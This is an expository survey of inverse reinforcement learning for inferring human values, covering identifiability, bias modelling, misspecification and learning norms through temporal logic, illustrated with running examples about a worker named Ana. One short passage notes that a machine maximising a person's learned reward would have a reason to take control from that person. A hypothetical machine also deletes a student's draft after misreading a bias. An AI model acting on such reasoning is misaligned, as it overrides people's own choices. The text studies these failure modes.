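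Economists more often fix a reference action, which is an action in each state whose reward they already know. In a well-known study of bus maintenance by John Rust, it was replacing the engine, which has a known cost. For Ana, the obvious choice is doing nothing, with a reward of 0. The calculation, which follows Kang's proof, then goes as follows:

1. Compare how often she takes each action. She helps 73% of the time and ignores the man 27% of the time, so helping is worth ln(0.73 / 0.27), or 1, more than ignoring in the long run.
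2. Find the long-run value of each state from the reference action. This value is the discounted value of the state that doing nothing leads to, minus the logarithm of the probability of doing nothing. In H and I, Ana always does nothing, and ln 1 = 0, so both states are worth 0.
3. Work out the rewards. Ignoring the man pays 0 and leads to a state worth 0, so its long-run value is 0. Helping must then have a long-run value of 1, and since it also leads to a state worth 0, its reward is 1.

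This recovers Ana's true reward. But if her true reward had been the outcome reward, she would have behaved the same way in the empty street. The calculation would again have given 1 for helping, and would have wrongly predicted that she helps 73% of the time in the busy street. The prediction would have been wrong because the calculation assumes that doing nothing has the same reward whether the man is standing or lying on the ground. The reference action leads the learner to attribute the reward to the act of helping, while the state-only assumption leads it to attribute the reward to the outcome, and we can't tell from her behaviour in the empty street which is right.

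Kang calls the reference action a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong reference reward can lead to wrong predictions in new conditions. Kang's point holds for fitting the observed behaviour, but Rawat and Rust's matters more for a machine that has to act in new conditions. The assumption is especially doubtful in ethics, where doing nothing can be a serious wrong.

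*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* offers more flexible versions, such as fixing the average reward across the actions in each state or using measured outcomes. In medicine, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply the average reward for each type of patient. These records add evidence beyond the observed choices, but only if the recorded outcome measures what the doctors cared about.

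Another approach is to prefer the simplest reward, as Ng and Russell did with their tie-breaker favouring small, mostly zero rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) applies a similar idea to people whose rewards change over time. Its first method looks for the reward function that changes least often, working backwards from the end of the record and extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour. The paper proves that this gives the fewest possible changes. Its second method looks for a reward built from as few features as possible, without anyone specifying the features beforehand.

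In Ana's case, a preference for simplicity would count against the shaped reward, which needs three non-zero numbers, but it would not separate the true reward from the outcome reward, which need only one each. Adding a preference for small numbers would select the outcome reward, because 0.11 is less than 1. But that number is small only because Ana collects the reward at every step, which is no evidence that she cares about outcomes.

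### Inferring severity from carefulness

People's caution can reveal how bad they think an outcome would be. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, start from the problem that ordinary avoidance looks much the same whether an outcome is unpleasant or catastrophic. But people also slow down and take more care when a catastrophe is possible, and the learner can observe this extra time and effort.

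They tested the idea on a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. For each move, the player chooses a level of care, c. The move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ and otherwise goes in a random direction. Taking care carries a penalty proportional to c.

A simplified case shows why this is informative. Suppose each level of care takes 1 point off the player's reward and halves the chance of a slip, and every slip means falling off the cliff. Another level is worth adding only if the fall is bad enough. A player who chooses level 3 must think a fall would lose them between 8 and 16 points, and one who chooses level 10 must think it would lose them between 1,024 and 2,048. We would learn much less from a player who could only approach the edge or stay away from it.

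As a baseline, Hanslope and Aitchison used a maximum-entropy method that ignores care. In theory it recovers the reward with unlimited data, but with 10,000 simulated games it greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. Their own method captured how severe the penalty was from 100 simulated games. It also did so from ten games played by one of the researchers, though the inferred rewards varied considerably. The method uses Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule with a cap of 1,000, so the size of the learned penalty may partly reflect the cap.

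This is a promising source of evidence, but the human test is very small, and the player set the level of care by holding down a key. In everyday life, the learner would have to infer care from something like speed, and people also slow down because they are tired or being watched. The method also assumes that demonstrators know where the dangers are and how much protection their care provides. It would underestimate the harm of anything that people treat carelessly because they don't know it is dangerous.

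### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Researchers can also accept the ambiguity and work out which predictions hold regardless. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, do this for AI agents. They assume the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise but not how the agent believes the world works. They also assume the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watched it.

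Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the observed patients, 40% have blood pressure at a certain level. All of these patients do well on A, and half do well on B. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The AI may not choose A for them, even though A had better results among the observed patients at that level.

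But the observations give no information about the other 60% of patients once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI might expect A to fail for all of them and B to succeed for all of them. Measured as a share of all patients, its estimate of A's advantage over B could then be as low as 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. By the same reasoning, its estimate of B's advantage over A could be as low as −0.8. Both minimums are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

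Bellot and colleagues prove that such bounds are exact, meaning that whenever the calculation does not rule out a decision, some set of beliefs fits all the observations and makes that decision the best one. In an example like this one, the observer cannot rule out any decision unless at least half the observed patients already have the new blood pressure, even if one treatment always works for those patients and the other never does.

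Observing the agent in more environments tightens the bounds, which supports the remedy that Amin and Singh proposed for rewards. But if the agent learns only that some part of its environment has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however long the record of its behaviour. Information about the new conditions can help but may not be enough. For example, when the medical AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have high blood pressure, the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

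Not knowing the agent's goal makes prediction harder still. Suppose the AI maximises its own measure of health, which classes a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when the official measure does. The lowest possible advantages then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. Without any assumption about how the two measures are related, both fall to −1, the lowest value possible, and past behaviour doesn't help with prediction. An IRL learner has a similar problem from the start, because it is trying to find the demonstrator's goal.

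Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an observer could tell if an agent believes its own decisions are fair. They call a decision fair to someone if the expected result would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, such as a different race. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with the agent believing its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense, and also with it believing they are very unfair.

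## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Every inference so far has relied on an assumption about how people turn their values into actions. We assumed that Ana is Boltzmann-rational, so sharing her lunch on 80% of days means that she values sharing and sometimes makes mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that without any such assumption, a learner could infer nothing about Ana's reward function, even from a perfect record of her behaviour.

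People often fall short of values they sincerely hold, including ethical ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. A planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if the planner turns that reward function into the policy the person follows. The learner has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the policy alone.

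Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof is that there is a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Mathematicians call this kind of result a "no free lunch" theorem because it shows that a method cannot learn anything without assumptions.

Suppose sharing is worth 1.39 to Ana and she is Boltzmann-rational, so she shares 80% of the time. She would also share 80% of the time if sharing were worth −1.39 to her and she chose perversely, with probability proportional to the exponential of minus the value. A machine would always share if it maximised the first reward and never share if it maximised the second.

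If the learner knows how Ana chooses, watching her in new environments can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. It doesn't help here, because reversing the planner and the reward together never changes a prediction. For example, if a hungrier colleague changes the value of sharing to 2.94 in the first case and −2.94 in the second, both versions of Ana share 95% of the time.

Two explanations of Ana that predict the same behaviour can lead a machine acting on her preferences to do opposite things. Physics doesn't have this problem. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use.

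Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine could do if it knows nothing about the reward. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

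The perverse Ana seems far-fetched, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations to far-fetched ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference solves the problem, using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find three "degenerate" explanations that are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be.

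Their policies fix one action in each situation, so we can apply the idea to Ana by treating each day as a separate situation. The table lists the three degenerate explanations, with the ordinary and perverse ones for comparison.

| Explanation | How Ana chooses | Her reward | A machine maximising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Usually does what she values | 1.39 for sharing | Always shares |
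| Perverse | Usually does the opposite | −1.39 for sharing | Never shares |
| Fully rational | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does that day | Shares on the same 80% of days |
| Fully anti-rational | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does that day | Shares only on the days she doesn't |
| Indifferent | Does the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Has no reason to do anything |

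The argument that the degenerate explanations are simple has three steps:

1. Given any planner and reward that fit, a short program can compute the behaviour by applying one to the other. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Given the behaviour, a few more lines of code are enough to build each degenerate explanation. The fully rational one, for example, needs only the instruction "give 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other".
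3. The degenerate explanations are therefore within a few lines of the simplest possible.

Reversing an explanation also takes only a few lines, so the perverse Ana is about as simple as the ordinary one.

The pair then argue that a sensible explanation of a real person is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is, for which goods and for which people. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ across cultures and individuals, so a sensible explanation contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

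This last part is a conjecture, but the negative conclusion hardly depends on it. The degenerate explanations are already close to the minimum complexity, so a sensible explanation could at best be about as simple. The proof does depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, but they would need to know that explanation first. Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent explanation as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but others could divide the complexity in whatever proportion was required.

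Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. Yet people routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs, not learned from observation, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The practical question is which assumptions to give a machine and how much harm results if they are slightly wrong.

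### Building in known human weaknesses

One reply is to use what psychologists know about the mistakes people make. Evans and colleagues model two weaknesses, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Such a person can change their mind simply because time passes.

Suppose that at noon Ana can either eat her whole lunch, for an immediate reward of 6, or share it, for a reward of 10 at one o'clock, and that k is 1 per hour. At eight in the morning, eating it all is worth 6/5 = 1.2 and sharing is worth 10/6 = 1.67, so she plans to share. At noon, eating it all is worth 6 and sharing is worth 10/2 = 5, so she eats it all. A learner that assumed Ana was Boltzmann-rational would see her eat it all most days and infer that she values eating the whole lunch more than sharing it.

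People who foresee their own weakness can reveal more about their values. Evans and colleagues distinguish "naive" planners, who don't expect to change their minds, from "sophisticated" ones, who do. A sophisticated Ana might give half her lunch away at eight, before she can be tempted. That would be good evidence that she values sharing, because someone who simply preferred to eat alone would have no reason to do it.

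One test of this idea used a simulated person choosing between a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop. In two of three episodes the person ended up at the doughnut shop, and in the other they took a long route to the café that avoided the doughnut shop. The model inferred the person's preferences, impatience, beliefs and randomness together, and gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

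Of 50 human judges who saw the same three episodes, 54% thought the person preferred the café. This is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree with the model, but it suggests that many don't assume the most frequent choice is the most valued one. In another test, judges who knew nothing about the person's preferences or beliefs attributed a single trip to the doughnut shop to a false belief or a taste for that shop more often than to temptation. Even people, then, seem to need to know something about what a person values before they can recognise temptation.

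A known bias can sometimes make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a traveller near a hole. A rational traveller walks away from the hole regardless of where the larger reward is, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows the traveller is optimistic learns where that reward is, which the rational traveller's choice would not reveal.

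A machine that assumes the wrong bias can infer the wrong values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A machine that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

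Models like the one Evans and colleagues built avoid the no-free-lunch theorem because they include only a few kinds of planner, all of which pursue what the person values, however badly. They also assume that the undiscounted values are the real ones. It's reasonable to say that Ana knows her values better when she plans at eight than when she is hungry at noon, but this is a judgement about Ana that her behaviour doesn't establish.

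### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias by having a neural network learn the planner. They accepted that they still needed some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and also either that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. When they assumed the person was close to optimal, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

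They tested this on 12 simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, or discounted hyperbolically, and half also chose with Boltzmann randomness. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the method with known rewards had the true reward for 7,000 of them. The table gives the true reward a machine would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

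| How the network got its planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the planner did better than assuming the wrong one, but using a neural network also reduced accuracy. For an optimal demonstrator, inference with an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their averages are more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests, because the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9% across all 12 demonstrators and scored just 8.7% on the one whose only fault was Boltzmann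 randomness. The networks also date from 2019, and better ones might lose less.

The last row of the table, the network with no starting assumption, is the most relevant to values. This network predicted behaviour better than any other method. With the walls moved, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, and the next best method predicted 63.6%. Yet the reward it inferred was almost useless, scoring the same 2.6% for every demonstrator. This suggests that the planner had absorbed nearly all the information in the demonstrations and the reward almost none. That result is close to the indifferent explanation, and a better network wouldn't fix it, because the theorem applies however well the network predicts.

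The successful versions relied heavily on extra information or assumptions. Researchers can easily supply the reward for 7,000 tasks when they wrote the rewards themselves, but doing the same for a person would require already knowing their values in most of the situations observed. Assuming that people are close to optimal is easier, but the assumption may fail precisely in cases of moral weakness. People may also plan differently in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so what a machine learns about someone's impatience with food may not apply to their patience with children.

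### Evidence beyond behaviour

Two people who act identically may be thinking differently, so a learner could try to examine their reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice calls Bob's bet with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat it, but Bob is playing very confidently. Two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand could explain her call. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he will.

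If Alice were a program, an inspector could read its code. One version of the program estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The inspector could tell these two motives apart from the code, but not from the call alone. But the inspector has to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. For a human Alice, the inspector would have to find out which activity in her brain represents it, which is much harder.

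Asking Alice what she wants is easier, but people's answers about their values can change with the order of the questions, and people are often blind to their own biases. An answer is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires an assumption about when people are honest and know what they want. That assumption is often much safer than assuming that people act on their values. For example, a smoker who says they want to quit is probably telling the truth, and that statement is better evidence of their values than their smoking is.

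### The cost of a slightly wrong model

Any practical learner will use a model of human choice that is somewhat wrong, which researchers call misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors each common model can tolerate if the learner has unlimited data:

- **The demonstrator always acts optimally.** This model tolerates no errors at all.
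- **The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational.** The learned reward still leads to the right best behaviour if, in every situation, the person takes the best action most often and every other action occasionally. It ranks all policies correctly only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, though the learner can be wrong about how random they are.

Suppose Ana shares her lunch with a colleague on 60% of days, eats alone on 30% and buys the colleague a sandwich on 10%. She thinks buying a sandwich is nearly as good as sharing, but she usually forgets that she could. A learner that assumes Ana is Boltzmann-rational correctly infers that sharing is best, but it also infers that eating alone is better than buying a sandwich. On a day when Ana's lunch can't be divided, it would therefore wrongly choose eating alone.

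The condition for correctly identifying the best behaviour is fairly easy to meet, since any pattern of occasional lapses satisfies it. But it fails when lapses are more common than good conduct, as with a smoker who wants to quit.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a distance between reward functions that is 0 when both rank all policies the same way and 1 when they are opposites. They prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce a learned reward at a distance of almost 1 from the true one. This result applies to Boltzmann-rational models and to any other model in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour.

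The result is sometimes less serious than it sounds. If Ana really shares on 50.1% of days and the record shows 49.9%, the inferred value of sharing changes from 0.004 to −0.004. The two rewards are opposites, so the distance is 1, but Ana barely cares either way. If she really shares on 80% of days and the record shows 79%, the inferred value falls only from 1.39 to 1.32. The theorem shows that no guarantee covers every possible reward, but it does not rule out inferring strongly held values accurately despite small errors.

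Errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions are more worrying. However small they are, the learned reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one. In the example of the man who has fallen in an empty street, suppose Ana's true reward is 1 for helping and 0 for ignoring him, and her discount factor is 0.91, but the machine assumes 0.9. It could then infer a reward of 1 for helping, −9 for ignoring him, and 1 for every later step that he stays on the ground. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later rewards add up to 9 and cancel the −9, so this reward fits her behaviour perfectly. At 0.91 they add up to 10.1, so ignoring him is worth 1.1, more than the 1 for helping. If someone corrected the discount factor without repeating the inference, the machine would leave him on the ground.

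A smaller error needs more extreme numbers to do the same damage. With a true discount factor of 0.901, the −9 and the 1 would have to be about ten times as large. Limiting the learner to plausible rewards may therefore prevent the worst cases, as the 2024 paper suggests, though it warns that the true reward must be among those allowed. The problem still matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely.

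### People who are still learning, or never do it perfectly

Two papers from 2026 replace the assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal with weaker assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who makes mistakes at first and improves with experience.

The first assumption is only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then learn which action is best by guessing that it is whatever the person did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's. But in general the observer can't learn anything else, because someone who always takes the best action doesn't reveal how much better it is than the others.

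Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a person who is always Boltzmann-rational about their current estimate of the reward, if that estimate converges to the truth. The observer counts how often the person takes each action and applies the Boltzmann formula to the totals. Suppose Ana shares on half of her first 20 days in the office and on 80% of days after that. After 100 days she has shared on 74% of them, so the observer infers a reward of 1.05. After 1,000 days she has shared on 79.4% of them, and the inferred reward is 1.35, close to the correct 1.39. Her early mistakes affect the estimate less as the observer sees more days, but the observer has to know how random Ana is, and the guarantee weakens if she takes some actions very rarely.

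This result is useful for apprentices and newcomers, but it doesn't cover moral weakness. It requires that a person's estimates converge to what they really value and that their choices follow those estimates. If a parent has known for 20 years that they should be more patient with their children and still isn't, further learning won't make their behaviour a better guide to their values.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from several people who each fall short in a different way. Someone supplies an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's conduct is from optimal, and the algorithm keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. Each new demonstrator can rule out more rewards, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

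They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which are useful shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so 0 would be perfect. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. For maximum-entropy IRL, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method rewards whatever the demonstrators do most often, and most of them walk past any given portal.

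In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made errors with the rest. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score solutions and checked how often it gave a correct solution a higher score than one with a single error. It did so 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for maximum-entropy IRL, which is worse than guessing.

The approach suits ethics well in one respect, because nobody is good at everything. One colleague may be honest but brusque, and another kind but unreliable. A learner that averaged their conduct would learn some of each fault, whereas this method could in principle learn from the strengths of both. It would work less well for a fault that everyone shares. In the portal experiment, at least one demonstrator knew about each portal. If no demonstrator had known about a portal, the data would not have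 shown its value.

The limits on each person's shortfall are also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If a limit is too strict, the method excludes the true reward, and if it is too loose, the demonstrator's behaviour adds no information about that reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance. For ethical conduct, though, someone would have to judge how far each person falls short of their values before the learner could infer those values.

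### Lapses and exceptions

Whether a learner counts something as a lapse can depend on seemingly technical details, such as which features it uses. Suppose Ana shares from Monday to Thursday and always eats alone on Friday, which is again 80% of days. If the learner's features don't include the day of the week, it treats the Fridays as random slips and infers that sharing is good, so a machine maximising this reward would share every day. If the features include the day, the learner infers that sharing is good except on Fridays, and the machine copies the exception.

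Ana may be tired and short-tempered by Friday and regret it afterwards. Or her colleague may prefer to be alone on Fridays, which would make eating separately considerate. The record of lunches is the same in both cases. Adding features usually makes a learner's predictions more accurate, but here it also makes the learner treat any regular lapse as a value. Lapses are often regular, because people tend to fail under particular conditions, such as tiredness, pressure or the absence of witnesses.

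The opposite error, treating a considered choice as a lapse, is also risky once a machine can influence people as well as observe them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an irrational person earns less reward from their own choices than a machine could earn by choosing for them. A machine that maximised the person's reward would therefore have a reason to take control. Their framework cannot yet represent self-determination. Ana might prefer to decide about her own Fridays, even if she sometimes decides badly, but a machine would leave those decisions to her only if the reward it had learned gave some value to her making them.

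## Norms, duties and the choice of ethical experts

A learner that observes someone eating alone every Friday can add the day of the week to its features. Reasons that lie in the past are harder to observe. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that a reward attached to present situations cannot represent duties that depend on the past, however good the demonstrations are.

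### A promise made in the morning

Suppose Ana's colleague is in a meeting every day until one o'clock. On one day in five, Ana promises at eight to save half of her own lunch for the colleague. Every day at noon, a hungry visitor asks Ana for half of her lunch. If she has promised it to her colleague, she keeps it, and otherwise she gives it to the visitor. She never gets this wrong, but the scene at noon looks the same whether or not she has made the promise.

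If the learner's states describe only the scene at noon, it observes Ana giving the half away on 80% of days and infers that giving it away is worth 1.39 more than keeping it. A machine that made the same promises as Ana and maximised this reward would break every promise. A machine that copied her frequencies would keep the half on a random 20% of days and do the wrong thing on 32% of days. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because none of them would record whether Ana had made a promise.

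Arnold and colleagues prove their point with an abstract example that works like a shuttle bus with three stops in a row. At the middle stop, the bus should carry on in the direction it was already going. Any reward that depends only on the current stop, the action and the next stop makes some fixed choice at the middle stop optimal. A bus that follows a fixed choice ends up going back and forth between two stops, and from its second visit to the middle stop at the latest, it goes the wrong way every time. Arnold and colleagues say that such a bus breaks the norms half the time, but that is true of a bus that chooses at random.

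Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the objection on a simulated care robot. The robot should give care only if the person's last signal was consent. At each step the person has a 10% chance of consenting and a 10% chance of withdrawing consent. If neither happens, the last signal still applies. The state records any new signal and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. Given 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, a standard IRL algorithm produced a robot that was wrong on 30% to 70% of steps in all 500 trials.

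This is about as bad as guessing, but the robot's lack of memory does not fully explain it. The researchers let the algorithm assign rewards only to the six possible states, not to actions. In this simulation an action has the same effect in every state, so a reward on states alone favours the same action everywhere, even when the person has just consented. A reward that also depended on actions could have produced perfect behaviour. It would reward the robot for obeying a new signal and otherwise for repeating its last action, which the state records. After one slip, that robot would repeat the mistake until the next signal. Still, a suitable reward exists, so the shuttle example is better evidence for the objection.

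### Adding the past to the state

As with the tenant's rent, the obvious reply is to add the missing fact, "Ana promised this morning", to the state. The learner would then see that she always keeps the half after a promise and always gives it away otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that a reward based on the past is always available if a person's preferences between histories satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice. Such preferences have a utility function, u, and the reward for each event is the change it makes:

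r(event) = u(history with the event) − u(history without it)

Giving the half away gets a low reward if the history contains a promise. But the machine may need a complete memory of its past to compute this reward.

Each yes-or-no fact about the past that is added to the state doubles the number of possible states, so ten such facts would turn the firefighting scenario's 400 states into about 410,000. If the state included a machine's whole history, the machine would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from one day to another. Someone therefore has to choose which facts to keep, and Kasenberg and colleagues argue that knowing which ones will matter is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm".

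That seems too strong. A designer could guess that promises matter without knowing when an emergency excuses breaking one, and leave the learner to work that out. IRL already depends on people to choose features of the present, and choosing facts about the past is the same kind of task. But there are many more facts about the past to choose from, and a designer is less likely to think of the right ones. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that a method that learned what to remember along with the reward could solve the problem, for example with a recurrent neural network, though people might not be able to interpret the network's memory.

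Other norms apply to combinations of choices. Suppose a shopkeeper may give two regular customers a discount or give it to neither, but must not favour one of them. Let a and b be the reward for giving the discount to the first and second customer, compared with not giving it. Giving both the discount is then worth a + b, giving it to neither is worth 0, and favouring one customer is worth a or b. For refusing both to beat favouring either, a and b must both be negative. But then a + b is lower than either of them, so giving both the discount is the worst policy. No reward that adds up the two choices in this way can make both fair policies better than both unfair ones.

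Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that three kinds of task each include cases that no Markov reward can express: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of courses of action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives as a general reason that any policy mixing the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal. It points out that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. By the same reasoning, none could require a doctor to draw lots fairly for the last dose of a medicine.

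Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or show that none exists. These algorithms could help a designer who can already say which conduct is acceptable, but an IRL learner is trying to find that out. Another option is to use several rewards. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that together they can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. The shopkeeper could have one reward for favouring the first customer and another for favouring the second, and keep both totals at zero or below.

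### Inferring explicit rules

Kasenberg and colleagues prefer to infer norms as sentences in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its main operators are G ("now and always"), F ("now or at some later time"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Ana's duty could be written as

G(promised → (saved U returned))

This means that whenever Ana makes a promise, the half stays saved until the colleague returns. Standard methods turn such a sentence into an automaton, a small program that reads events one at a time and stores only what it needs to check the sentence. Here that is little more than whether a promise is outstanding. The rule therefore determines what to add to the state, and the designer only has to supply basic facts such as "promised" and "saved".

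The search for a norm works as follows:

1. Propose a sentence and build its automaton.
2. Combine the automaton's memory with the environment's states, and work out the demonstrator's policy in this larger set of states.
3. Compute the policy's violation cost, which is the smallest number of time steps that someone would have to leave out for the rest to satisfy the sentence. Later steps count for less.
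4. Subtract the violation cost of behaving at random. This eliminates sentences that are true whatever anyone does.
5. Keep the sentences that offer the best combinations of a low score and a short length, vary them, and repeat.

The result is a rule that people can read. In *AI Ethics*, Kasenberg cites this as another advantage over a reward function, which is only a table of numbers and becomes harder to check as the states get more complex.

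The experimental evidence for norm inference is weaker. Kasenberg and colleagues tested it on a 4-by-4 grid where the demonstrator maximised a random reward and followed no norm. In many of the 50 trials, a machine that followed the inferred norms earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. They did not report running norm inference on the care robot's task. They expected it to find the consent rule in principle, but only after a long search, because the rule is complicated. Their comparison therefore shows that IRL fails at that task, but not that norm inference succeeds.

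*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) deals with unreliable records by grouping together the sequences of events that each record might represent, and requiring the learned rule to be true of at least one sequence in each group. The rules it learned matched the true ones more closely than those of existing methods. This could help with promises, since a microphone may not pick up whether Ana said "I will" or "I might".

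However, logic cannot simply replace rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that temporal logic can express some rankings of policies that ordinary rewards cannot, and vice versa. Arnold and colleagues propose a machine that uses both. It would first limit itself to the conduct that best satisfies its norms, then maximise reward within those limits.

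### When norms clash

People often have to break one norm to keep another. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, multiply each norm's violation cost by a weight and add up the results. A machine that knows the weights can choose the conduct with the lowest total. An earlier paper, *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), reports that choosing this way produced reasonable behaviour in four vacuum-cleaning scenarios. The inverse method infers the weights by treating the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational about violation costs and adjusting the weights until the predicted actions match the observed ones as closely as possible.

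They tested it on a 3-by-3 grid. The demonstrator started in the bottom-left corner and had two norms, always to be in the top-left ("good") cell and never to be in the "bad" cell between those two corners. One move in five went in the wrong direction. For each set of weights, the algorithm received ten demonstrations of ten steps. Its candidate norms also included two false ones, to avoid the good cell and to stay in the bad one.

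| True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Demonstrator's behaviour | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | Goes straight through the bad cell | 0.668, 0.332 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | Goes around it through the centre | 0.324, 0.673 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | Goes around it by the far side | 0.082, 0.898 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | Ignores the good cell | 0, 0.934 |

In the first three cases, the machine copied the demonstrator's policy exactly. But in the first case, it inferred that reaching the good cell mattered twice as much as avoiding the bad one, although the demonstrator weighted them equally. The demonstrations could not determine the relative weights, because the route is the same whenever the bad cell's weight is less than about 1.82 times the good cell's.

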